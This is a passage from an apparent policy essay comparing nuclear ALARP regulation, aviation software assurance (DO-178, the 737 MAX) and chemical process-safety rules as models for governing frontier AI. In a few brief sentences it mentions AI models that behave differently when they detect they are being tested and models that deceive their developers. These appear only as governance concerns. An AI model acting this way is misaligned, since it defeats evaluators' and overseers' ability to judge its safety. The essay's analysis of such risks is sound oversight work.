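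The numerical objectives have tightened in a similar way. ONR's predecessor lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had barely changed. Defenders of the objectives reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton says companies still treat them as targets, partly because paying for an upgrade seems easier than arguing with an inspector.

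The review also objects that ALARP leaves out the harm of not building a reactor. If a reactor never opens, more gas may be burned, which affects the climate and public health, and inspectors cannot weigh this in individual decisions. This objection is serious, but the review's case studies are harder to assess because it does not cite the evidence behind them.

Lawyers disagree about how disproportionate to the risk a precaution must be before an employer is excused from taking it. Early judgments required only disproportion, and later ones required gross disproportion. In a 2011 ruling by Britain's highest court (also discussed in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*), Lord Mance called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Fingleton wanted legislation to replace it with a broader test of proportionality that would consider, among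 other things, whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. He also wanted the government to direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as satisfying ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to.

The UK government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was more cautious about this one. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to have an expert panel clarify what counts as tolerable in the nuclear sector. It left the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation harm unchanged. Operators, rather than regulators, would identify relevant good practice, including practice from other dangerous industries.

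Progress has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that only ten of the 47 recommendations were well advanced by the end of September, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile published a policy in which it emphasizes that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ONR has also issued new guidance on safety cases. ONR expected to publish revised assessment principles in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026). The academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the reforms rest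 on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks.

On July 1, 2026, the American regulator, the NRC (2026), proposed going further by removing ALARA from its radiation rules, arguing that it can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". Plants would still have to take prescribed precautions and stay below the existing dose limits. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that designers of new reactors have been trying to hit "a moving target" because nobody can tell them how much shielding is reasonable. Nieh expected little change at existing plants. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) notes that the proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances.

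The American proposal depends on a dose limit that people can check. A worker's badge records the dose, so a regulator who drops the duty to reduce doses below the limit can still enforce the limit itself. AI has no such measurable limit, so a regulator who dropped the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would have much less left to enforce.

### ALARP and unbounded harm

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to learn from older industries how to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They point out that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, and a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite", and so would the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may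 choose to deploy a system once the effort of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Under ALARP, if a harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that might reduce the probability at all, including never deploying the model.

Giving the harm a finite value avoids the infinity, but the value is still enormous. Eight billion deaths at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth £16 billion, and cutting it by one in a billion would be worth £16 million. Nobody can verify reductions that small, so no test could settle a £16 billion disagreement between a developer who claims that a safeguard has no effect and a critic who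 claims that it cuts the chance by one in a million.

ALARP is more useful here as a process requirement. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record each danger, what they did about it, and why they accepted the remaining risk. An outsider can then ask why a developer left out a particular safeguard, and can see that a cheap, effective one is missing without having to put a price on extinction. Used this way, ALARP depends on good practice.

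AI has little settled good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that other industries have established standards from which to derive safety requirements, while advanced AI does not. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so quickly. A regulator could treat whatever the leading companies do as good practice, but if every company omitted an important safeguard, its absence would look normal. Other fields can supply some practices, such as independent checking and strict control of changes, but less guidance on models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues recommended against using neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, in high-integrity systems because the networks' behavior can be unpredictable and hard to validate.

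The ratchet that Fingleton criticizes might be useful in a field as young as AI. If one developer showed that a stronger filter worked at a reasonable cost, its competitors would have to adopt something as good or explain why they could not. This could be wasteful in an industry whose remaining risks are tiny, but AI developers have not shown that their remaining risks are that small.

### Who pays, and who can say stop

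Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. For an advanced model, this would ordinarily be the developer, who pays for safeguards and collects the revenue. Most of the people who could die in a catastrophe have no say in the decision and no share of the profits. Mines had the same imbalance, since the Coal Board saved the cost of the props while Edwards walked under the roof. But his widow could sue, and the threat of such suits gives owners a reason to be careful. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and the damages from a large enough catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay.

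Competition also complicates the cost side of the comparison. Asquith counted time as a cost, and an AI developer might say that a three-month delay would cost it billions because a rival would release first. If a regulator accepted that argument, stronger competition would lower the standard of safety that ALARP requires. The regulator could refuse to count losses to competitors, or impose the same delay on all developers. Fingleton's proposed test, if lawmakers extended it to AI, would work against these options, since developers could argue that a strict safeguard prevents a desirable activity.

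In the British nuclear scheme, regulators can stop a plant mainly on the grounds that its risk exceeds the upper level. Below that level, an operator who has adopted every reasonably practicable measure may continue, however much risk remains. If nobody can tell whether an AI system's risk is above the upper level, its developer could argue that it has complied by using every available safeguard, even if the true risk were 10% a year.

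A regulator could treat shutting down as one more safety measure and compare its cost with its benefit. If stopping a project would sacrifice £500 billion and extinction is priced at £16 quadrillion, stopping would be worth the cost as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 32,000. The stricter factor of ten would lower that threshold to one in 320,000. Many experts' guesses are far above both figures and some are at zero, so the regulator's decision would depend on whose guess it believed.

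Sizewell B suggests a more practical way to stop a project. The inspectorate withheld consent until the owner had made an acceptable case, so uncertainty counted against the owner, as it had against the Coal Board in 1949. An AI regulator with licensing powers could do the same, but it would still have to decide what case is good enough. That decision was easier for the Sizewell assessors because they knew what the software was supposed to do and could work out how reliable the plant needed it to be, and because a wired backup covered the more likely faults.

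## Mandated engineering practice: how airliner software is approved

The assessors of Sizewell B's software settled for a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands. The target for airliner software can be one failure in a billion hours, yet aviation regulators approve the software without estimating its failure rate. They check that the developers followed a prescribed process, known as development assurance. The numerical target still applies to the aircraft and its systems, but a process requirement replaces it for the software.

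### Where one in a billion comes from

Under American guidance, a catastrophic failure (one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing) must be so unlikely that nobody anticipates it during "the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". As noted earlier, Rushby derives the target from 100 aircraft that fly about 10^7 hours in total, each with 100 possible catastrophic failures. Allowing one accident across all of them gives

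1 / (10^7 × 100) = 10^-9 per hour for each failure.

This is looser than the wording. If all 100 failures were exactly at their limits, the fleet would have one catastrophe on average over its life, with about a 63% chance of at least one. Popular airliners have much larger fleets today. A type with 5,000 aircraft would fly 50 times as many hours and could have about 50 catastrophes without any single failure exceeding its limit. In the guidance, the figure is only an aid to engineering judgment.

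### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Makers of hydraulic pumps can use tests and repair records to estimate how often the pumps wear out. Software fails instead because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, and it will fail in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur.

Engineers disagree about whether software has a useful failure rate. Rushby thinks it does, because the circumstances that trigger a bug arise with some probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reply that this probability seldom stays constant. One of their examples is a program that mishandles February 29. If it had started running on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day. The 3/n rule would have put its chance of failure below about one in 11,700 per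 hour. A statistician could object that the sample is unrepresentative because it contains no leap day, but the testers would have had to suspect the bug to notice this.

The dispute makes little difference at 10^-9, since Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot come close to demonstrating so low a failure rate. Aviation relies instead on DO-178, a set of guidelines from an industry committee that regulators accept as the normal route to approval. Version B appeared in 1992 and version C in 2011. DO-178C warns developers not to infer a failure rate from a software level, although the general standard behind many chemical plants' safety systems assigns failure rates to its levels. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby explains that safety analysis works down from the aircraft through its systems and stops at the software requirements. Programmers must then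 implement those requirements correctly.

### One function, from hazard to test

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's exhaust forward to slow an airliner after landing. In 1991, one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Suppose the software on a new airliner must keep the reversers locked until the wheels are on the ground.

Analysts list the ways this function could go wrong and rate the worst effect of each. If the reversers stay locked after landing, the pilots still have brakes, so the analysts might rate that failure as major. If a reverser deploys in flight, the plane may crash, which is catastrophic. The most severe rating determines the level, so this software is level A.

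| Worst effect of a failure | Associated limit per flight-hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A | 66 | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | 10^-5 | C | 57 | 62 |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | 28 | 26 |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that every requirement can be traced to the code that carries it out. In DO-178B, level B adds eight objectives to those of level C. Most of them are extra reviews, such as checking whether the design suits the computer it will run on. At higher levels, people other than the original programmers must also do more of the checking. Designers can sometimes keep a complicated program out of level A by adding a simple level A monitor that watches for dangerous outputs.

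DO-178B adds only one objective at level A, a stricter test of the code called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the program should unlock the reversers only if the left and right landing gear both carry weight. At level B, the tests must make this decision come out both ways. Two cases are enough, one with weight on both sides and one with weight on neither. A faulty program that checks only the left gear would pass both. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the testers need a case with weight only on the left and another with weight only on the right. The left-only case would reveal the fault, because the program would unlock the reversers when it should not.

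A program can pass these tests and still contribute to an accident. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down on one side several seconds before the other. Daniels and Tudor explain that its software followed a requirement to deploy the reversers and the spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift) only when both sides carried weight. The delay in deploying them contributed to the plane running off the end of the runway.

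### What eight more objectives buy

Nothing in DO-178 shows that its levels deliver the failure rates in the table. As Rushby points out, nobody can say how eight more objectives reduce a failure rate from 10^-5 to 10^-7, or how one more coverage test reduces it to 10^-9. Coverage tests cannot measure a failure rate, because testers choose the cases to exercise the logic of the code rather than to match real use. DO-178C changed the number of added objectives to seven between levels C and B and two between B and A, but the associated failure-rate limits stayed the same.

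The committee presumably had reasons for each objective but did not publish them. This matters when a developer wants to use a newer method, which is allowed if it serves the same intent. Rushby suggests that the coverage test checks the code thoroughly in case the compiler (the program that translates it for the machine) has introduced an error, exposes code that no requirement calls for, and forces engineers to write detailed requirements. A mathematical proof about the original code would not catch an error introduced by the compiler, so whether it could replace the test depends on which of these benefits the committee had in mind.

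### The probability that software is perfect

Littlewood, who wrote about the Sizewell assessment, proposed a way to connect the required activities to the failure rate, and Rushby developed it. They call a program perfect if it will never fail. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because a correct program only has to meet its written requirements, which may be wrong. An assessor cannot be certain that a program is perfect, but may reasonably believe that level A work makes perfection more likely than level C work does.

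The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed safety arguments also gives the chance that the program fails on a randomly chosen demand:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. An imperfect program can at worst fail every time, so P(fails) is at most P(imperfect).

Assessors can combine this with testing. Suppose tests show that the program fails at most once in 1,000 demands even if it is imperfect, and the assessors put the chance that it is imperfect at one in ten. If these two judgments are independent, the chance of failure on any demand is at most one in 10,000. Rushby suggests that nuclear assessors could do much less testing this way.

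The probability that a program is perfect also fits the wording of the aviation rule better than an hourly failure rate does. A program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing during the life of the fleet, whether the fleet flies ten million hours or 500 million.

However, to support a failure rate of 10^-9 by this argument alone, an assessor would have to be 99.9999999% sure that the program is perfect. Rushby leaves open whether anyone could defend even 10^-5. The probability is also a degree of belief, so an outsider who does not share that belief cannot use it to verify that a target has been met. The argument explains why more checking should help, but not how much any one objective contributes.

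### How good is the safety record?

Airlines had about 27,000 commercial jets in service when Daniels and Tudor wrote. They report that in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements. This record accumulated on flights with passengers on board, and nobody had verified the software against 10^-9 before it flew. Levy and Perl nevertheless take aviation's record as proof that verifiable numerical limits are possible for very complex systems.

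The record is also only just long enough to support the number. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the current fleet flies about 81 million hours a year, or 2.4 billion in 30 years. The actual total for the past 30 years is lower because the fleet was smaller for most of that time. The 3/n rule requires three billion failure-free hours for a single system, and analysts can approach that total only by pooling flight hours from programs that different companies wrote for different aircraft.

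Rushby offers two readings of the evidence and does not know which is right. In the first, airliner software fails less than once in a billion hours because of DO-178B. In the second, several serious incidents suggest that the actual rate is nearer once in 10 million hours, and DO-178B is only partly responsible for it. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively without claiming formal credit for it, and this testing might account for a factor of 1,000, leaving DO-178B responsible for a factor of 10,000. The record cannot show which reading is correct, because no airline flies a comparison fleet with software developed without meeting the DO-178B objectives.

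Rushby counts one accident as probably due to software. In 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down near Learmonth, Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The software failed to filter out false readings of the plane's angle to the airflow. Rushby traces this type of problem to flawed requirements, and Daniels and Tudor also consider requirements the weak point. Their claim about the safety record excludes accidents in which software correctly implemented a bad requirement, although the distinction makes no difference to passengers.

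### Downer's explanation

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers establish that machines are safe, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations cannot account for what engineers know about airliners. Every test involves a judgment about whether it resembles real flight closely enough, and small errors in such judgments would swamp a figure like 10^-9. Engineers trust a new airliner largely because it resembles old ones. Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable, and thinks this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for decades, and investigators study each accident closely so that engineers can correct the cause.

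Concorde fits this account. It passed a demanding certification, but its design was radical and airlines flew only 14 of them. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, after about 90,000 flights. That is a rate of around 11 per million flights, far worse than ordinary jets. One crash is weak evidence, though, since without it the rate would have been zero.

Development assurance and Downer's explanation are compatible. Tracing each requirement to its code makes it easier to see what a change affects, which helps engineers carry experience over from one version to the next. The expense of repeating the work may also discourage unnecessary changes. But if Downer is right, a new industry that adopted the 71 objectives of level A would get only part of aviation's safety, because it would lack aviation's decades of service experience.

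The conditions Downer describes may be weakening in aviation itself. Rushby estimated that the amount of software on aircraft doubles every two years while the density of bugs stays constant. Manufacturers also combine functions that used to run on separate computers, where a fault in one function could not easily spread to another.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 had been flying for about half a century when Boeing introduced the MAX version, whose larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

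Boeing's analysts rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. They assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and correct it with a familiar procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the nose down, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause this. A failed sensor would also set off several warnings, which could confuse the pilots. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the rating stayed the same.

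A catastrophic rating would have ruled out any design in which a single failure could cause the accident. A failure rated major is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a design with one sensor can meet that limit. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have 30 such failures annually.

On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, another false reading activated MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed with 157 people on board.

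According to Daniels and Tudor, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly. More coverage tests would therefore not have prevented the crashes, because correct code would still have pushed the nose down. The mistake was in the requirements and in the hazard rating that let them pass. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

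Downer's argument is consistent with this case, since the 737's long record did not cover a function that earlier versions lacked. But the case also shows that slow design change can be dangerous, because a new hazard can look like a minor modification when the aircraft is familiar.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers seeking approval for a new airliner design must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* shows that the agency issued an interim policy on some of these duties only in November 2023. The law also restricts what the FAA may delegate to company employees, who had carried out much of the certification work on its behalf.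 The agency must now check the assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates decisions on critical design features. Congress did not change the DO-178 objectives and focused on the information and assumptions behind the hazard rating.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Machine learning doesn't fit DO-178 well. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, explain that nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a neural network. Coverage tests also lose their value, because every input exercises all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

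The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules for AI before it approves many applications. It published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) says that AI must not lower safety expectations, but acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how a trained system behaves.

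EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and training. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, record how they produced each version of the model, and test it on data not used to train it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only systems that are trained on labeled examples before use and have no machine-learning component that needs level A or B. EASA's latest concept paper, published for comment in June 2026, looks ahead to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present.

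The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. One project involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. In its 2024 roadmap presentation, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change once in use, from "learning" AI, which does. Its first approvals will be for learned AI.

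Both regulators take part in a joint committee that is writing the machine-learning counterpart to DO-178 for two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to models that do not change in use and to level C or below. The committee still had to work through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

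According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. This objection applies to process requirements generally. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This would bring measurement back into software approval, though at error rates far above 10^-9. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an official research report, concludes that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances before such systems can take on safety-critical work.

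### Does frontier AI meet aviation's conditions?

An airliner type may fly for decades with modest changes, but frontier AI developers replace their leading models within months, and retraining can change a model's behavior in ways that no list of changes would show. A regulator could require developers to freeze a model after approval, as the aviation drafts do. That would make the model's record easier to interpret, but little of that record would count toward the next model.

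Written requirements are harder still. Several developers publish long documents describing how a model should behave. But a sentence such as "do not help anyone build a weapon" leaves much more to interpretation than a rule about landing gear, and developers cannot trace it to the parts of the model that carry it out. DO-178 starts after the safety requirements have been written, so copying it would leave out the step that has caused most of aviation's software trouble, which is writing those requirements.

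Feedback is more promising, because popular models handle so many requests that developers can discover ordinary mistakes much faster than airlines can. Regulators have also begun to ask about more serious events. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Aviation goes further, with flight recorders, independent investigators who publish their findings, and regulators who can order a repair to every aircraft of a type. AI governance could copy much of this, but misuse of a model may leave no evidence that anything went wrong, and lessons from an irreversible catastrophe would come too late.

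The 737 MAX suggests that an AI regulator should start by checking how a model's danger was rated. A capability threshold works much like a hazard rating, because the result determines which safeguards the developer must apply, and the developer usually does the rating. If a company wrongly concludes that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon, it could follow every procedure and still apply only the safeguards meant for a less dangerous model. An outside body could check that conclusion and the assumptions about human behavior it rests on, such as how quickly a reviewer would notice a model misbehaving.

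A regulator who rated frontier models by their worst plausible effect, as aviation regulators rate software, would have to put them at level A. The joint committee's draft stops at level C because its members have not agreed on any practices for machine learning at levels A and B.

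## Mandated management systems: chemical plants and AI developers

Aviation regulators can give every software team the same list of objectives because the teams do similar work. Chemical plants have less in common. A refinery, a fertilizer factory and a city waterworks may each hold enough poisonous or flammable material to kill people, but a checklist for one would miss many dangers at the others. American regulators therefore make each firm study its own plant, write its own safety rules and follow them. Most AI law now takes the same approach.

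Some chemical regulators do set risk targets. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) explain in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that Dutch planning rules limited the individual risk from a new plant to 10^-6 per year. Individual risk is the chance that an accident at the plant would kill someone who stayed at one spot nearby, day and night, for a year. But whether a plant meets such a limit can depend on who does the calculation.

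### Seven teams assess one ammonia plant

In the European project ASSURANCE (1998 to 2001), seven teams from six countries separately assessed the same ammonia storage site. One team came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates such sites. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten small pressurized tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for loading trucks. All the teams received the same documents and had one chance to visit the site and question the staff.

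Each team searched for possible accidents in its own way, and the project also gave them all the same list of 11. Six teams estimated how often the listed accidents would happen. For a break or disconnection between a truck and its loading arm, the estimates ranged from once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years, a 25,000-fold difference.

Much of the disagreement came from mundane choices. For one feed pipe, the length the teams analyzed ranged from 10 to 1,000 meters. Some teams assumed that equipment ran all year, while others counted only the hours of actual use. The teams took failure rates from different handbooks, and sometimes different rates from the same handbook.

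The coordinators blamed part of the disagreement on the exercise itself, because the analysts did not know the plant and the list was ambiguously worded. They gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. For seven of the 11 accidents, the estimates now agreed to within a factor of 100. For the truck's loading arm, they still differed 14,000-fold, because one team had split the accident into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the rest. For the bursting of a truck's tank, the spread grew from about 150-fold to more than 3,000-fold.

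The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would travel. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the large tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid, and one team considered only a partly broken roof. For a burst tank on a ship, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers, partly because nobody knew how much ammonia would evaporate from the surface of the water.

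A planner applying the Dutch limit could reach a different decision depending on which team assessed the plant. Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk, and the average distance at which the risk fell to 10^-6 per year ranged from 820 to 1,676 meters. If the nearest homes were a kilometer away, the plant would have met the limit according to two teams and exceeded it according to the other three. The planner also couldn't rely on each team's stated uncertainty, because in an earlier European exercise on system reliability, the participating teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their results.

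The teams agreed better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies put a burst truck tank among the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. It placed a failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely accidents because four things had to go wrong, but four of the other six teams placed it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is of little use unless somebody also judges how good each barrier is. Nobody knew the true frequencies, so the exercise could not show which team was closest.

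### Failure rates for valves, prescribed methods for software

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, keeps numerical targets but limits where engineers must calculate them. Suppose an ammonia tank has an automatic shutoff, in which a sensor detects high pressure and a small computer closes a valve. In the standard's terms, the shutoff can fail because a part wears out (a random hardware failure) or because somebody made a mistake in the design, the program or the installation (a systematic failure).

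Engineers can calculate the first kind. If the valve sticks once in 100 years on average and a technician tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months. The chance that it is stuck when the tank needs it is therefore about 1/100 × 1/2, or 0.5%. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.04%. The standard defines four safety integrity levels by such figures:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
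|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

By this calculation, the valve reaches level 2 with yearly tests and level 3 with monthly ones. But at the higher levels the standard usually also requires duplicate parts, however good the calculated figure.

Monthly tests do not help with a programming mistake, because the program will pass unless a test happens to recreate the conditions that trigger the mistake. For systematic failures like this, the standard therefore lists techniques and grades how strongly each is recommended at each level. Formal methods, which describe and check a program mathematically, become "highly recommended" only at level 4. A developer must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique, and at level 4 the assessor must come from a separate organization.

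This resembles the development assurance that governs airliner software, except that each level also sets a maximum failure rate. For a system that runs continuously, level 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, argues that nobody can support a claim that software meets this limit. Good programmers at the time left about one defect in every 4,000 lines of code, and the best company Ladkin knew of left one in 25,000. At those rates, a program as long as the one at Sizewell B would contain between four and 25 defects. Many would be harmless or very rarely triggered, but testing misses the rarely triggered ones. In IBM's records from the late 1970s, a third of customers' reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use.

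Ladkin also points out that nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a development process and the quality of the resulting software. The evidence is two decades old, but the objection applies to any rule that prescribes methods instead of results. Ladkin prefers mathematically rigorous development, which demonstrably eliminates whole classes of error, and would abandon claims of extremely low failure rates.

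IEC 61508's distinction between random and systematic failures offers little help with the AI catastrophes that worry governments. Chips in a data center fail at random, but if a model helps someone build a weapon or deceives its developer, the cause lies in how people trained and deployed it. The standard has no method for calculating the probability of such failures.

### What an American chemical plant must write down

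In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress later ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, to write rules against chemical accidents. OSHA responded with *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which covers sites that hold more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. The threshold for ammonia is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), less than a fifth of what one of the trucks in the ASSURANCE exercise carried.

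*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the owner of an ammonia tank to first record how toxic and corrosive ammonia is, the maximum amount the site will hold, the safe limits of temperature and pressure, and the engineering codes the equipment follows.

A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. At least one member must have worked with the equipment, and another must know the chosen method. The team might use a hazard and operability study, going through the plant pipe by pipe and asking what would happen if the flow were higher or lower than intended, or reversed. It must also consider past incidents, human error, the location of buildings and what would happen if the safeguards failed. Managers must resolve each recommendation and record what they did.

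The owner then writes instructions for startup, normal running and emergencies, and trains the operators in them. Before changing anything other than replacing a part with an equivalent one, the owner must write down the technical reason for the change and its effect on safety. Other duties come with deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Begin investigating a catastrophic release or a near miss | Within 48 hours |
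| Certify that operating instructions are current | Every year |
| Retrain operators | At least every 3 years |
| Audit compliance with the rule | At least every 3 years |
| Update the hazard analysis | At least every 5 years |

None of these steps requires the team to estimate how often accidents will happen. The team may draw a fault tree but need not put numbers in it, and the rule requires only a "qualitative evaluation" of how failed safeguards could harm workers. The rule also doesn't state how much risk is acceptable.

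Inspectors can check most of this quickly. They can read the training records, ask an operator to explain the emergency shutdown, and compare the relief valve with the drawings. They can also check the equipment against "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which the industry has built up over many decades. Judging the quality of the hazard analysis is much harder. If the team never considered a truck backing into the tank, its file may look as complete as one from a team that did. The compliance audit may also miss the omission, because the rule lets the firm's own employees carry it out.

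### When firms should write their own rules

Regulators can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its actions have results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses these stages to compare three types of rule. Management-based regulation governs planning. A technology standard governs what the firm does, such as fitting a certain filter. A performance standard governs results, such as how much smoke leaves the chimney.

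Performance standards work well if the government can measure results cheaply. Technology standards work well if firms are similar and their methods change slowly, so that one solution suits them all. Coglianese and Lazer find a strong case for making firms plan for themselves where neither condition holds. Neither holds for chemical accidents, because a plant can run badly for years without an accident and OSHA's rule covered more than 25,000 very different sites. The firm also knows more about its own pipes and staff than a visiting inspector could learn.

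The weakness of mandated management systems is that a firm may prefer not to find its own hazards. Suppose a firm thinks a safety review has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million. The review is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose the review also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix, and the regulator will make the firm fix whatever it finds. The review's expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the firm would avoid it even if it were free. Regulators who enforce a firm's plans therefore also need to see how the firm made them.

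Coglianese and Lazer find that inspectors have struggled to do this. In the 1990s, American regulators began requiring food companies to identify the points where food could become contaminated and to set limits for each. Three years into the program for fish, most processors still had plans that broke the rules. Inspectors came once a year and looked at one product line, and about half the time that line was not running. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but few were trained to judge a plant's plan, so they could check only whether the plant followed it. Staff in two large offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

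### Does it work?

The best evidence comes from pollution laws. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic materials. Some of these laws required very little. Massachusetts factories had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out, though about 80% of the factories in one survey said they had completed at least some of their planned projects.

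Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 factories to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere. Factories subject to the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. But the factories reported these releases themselves, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

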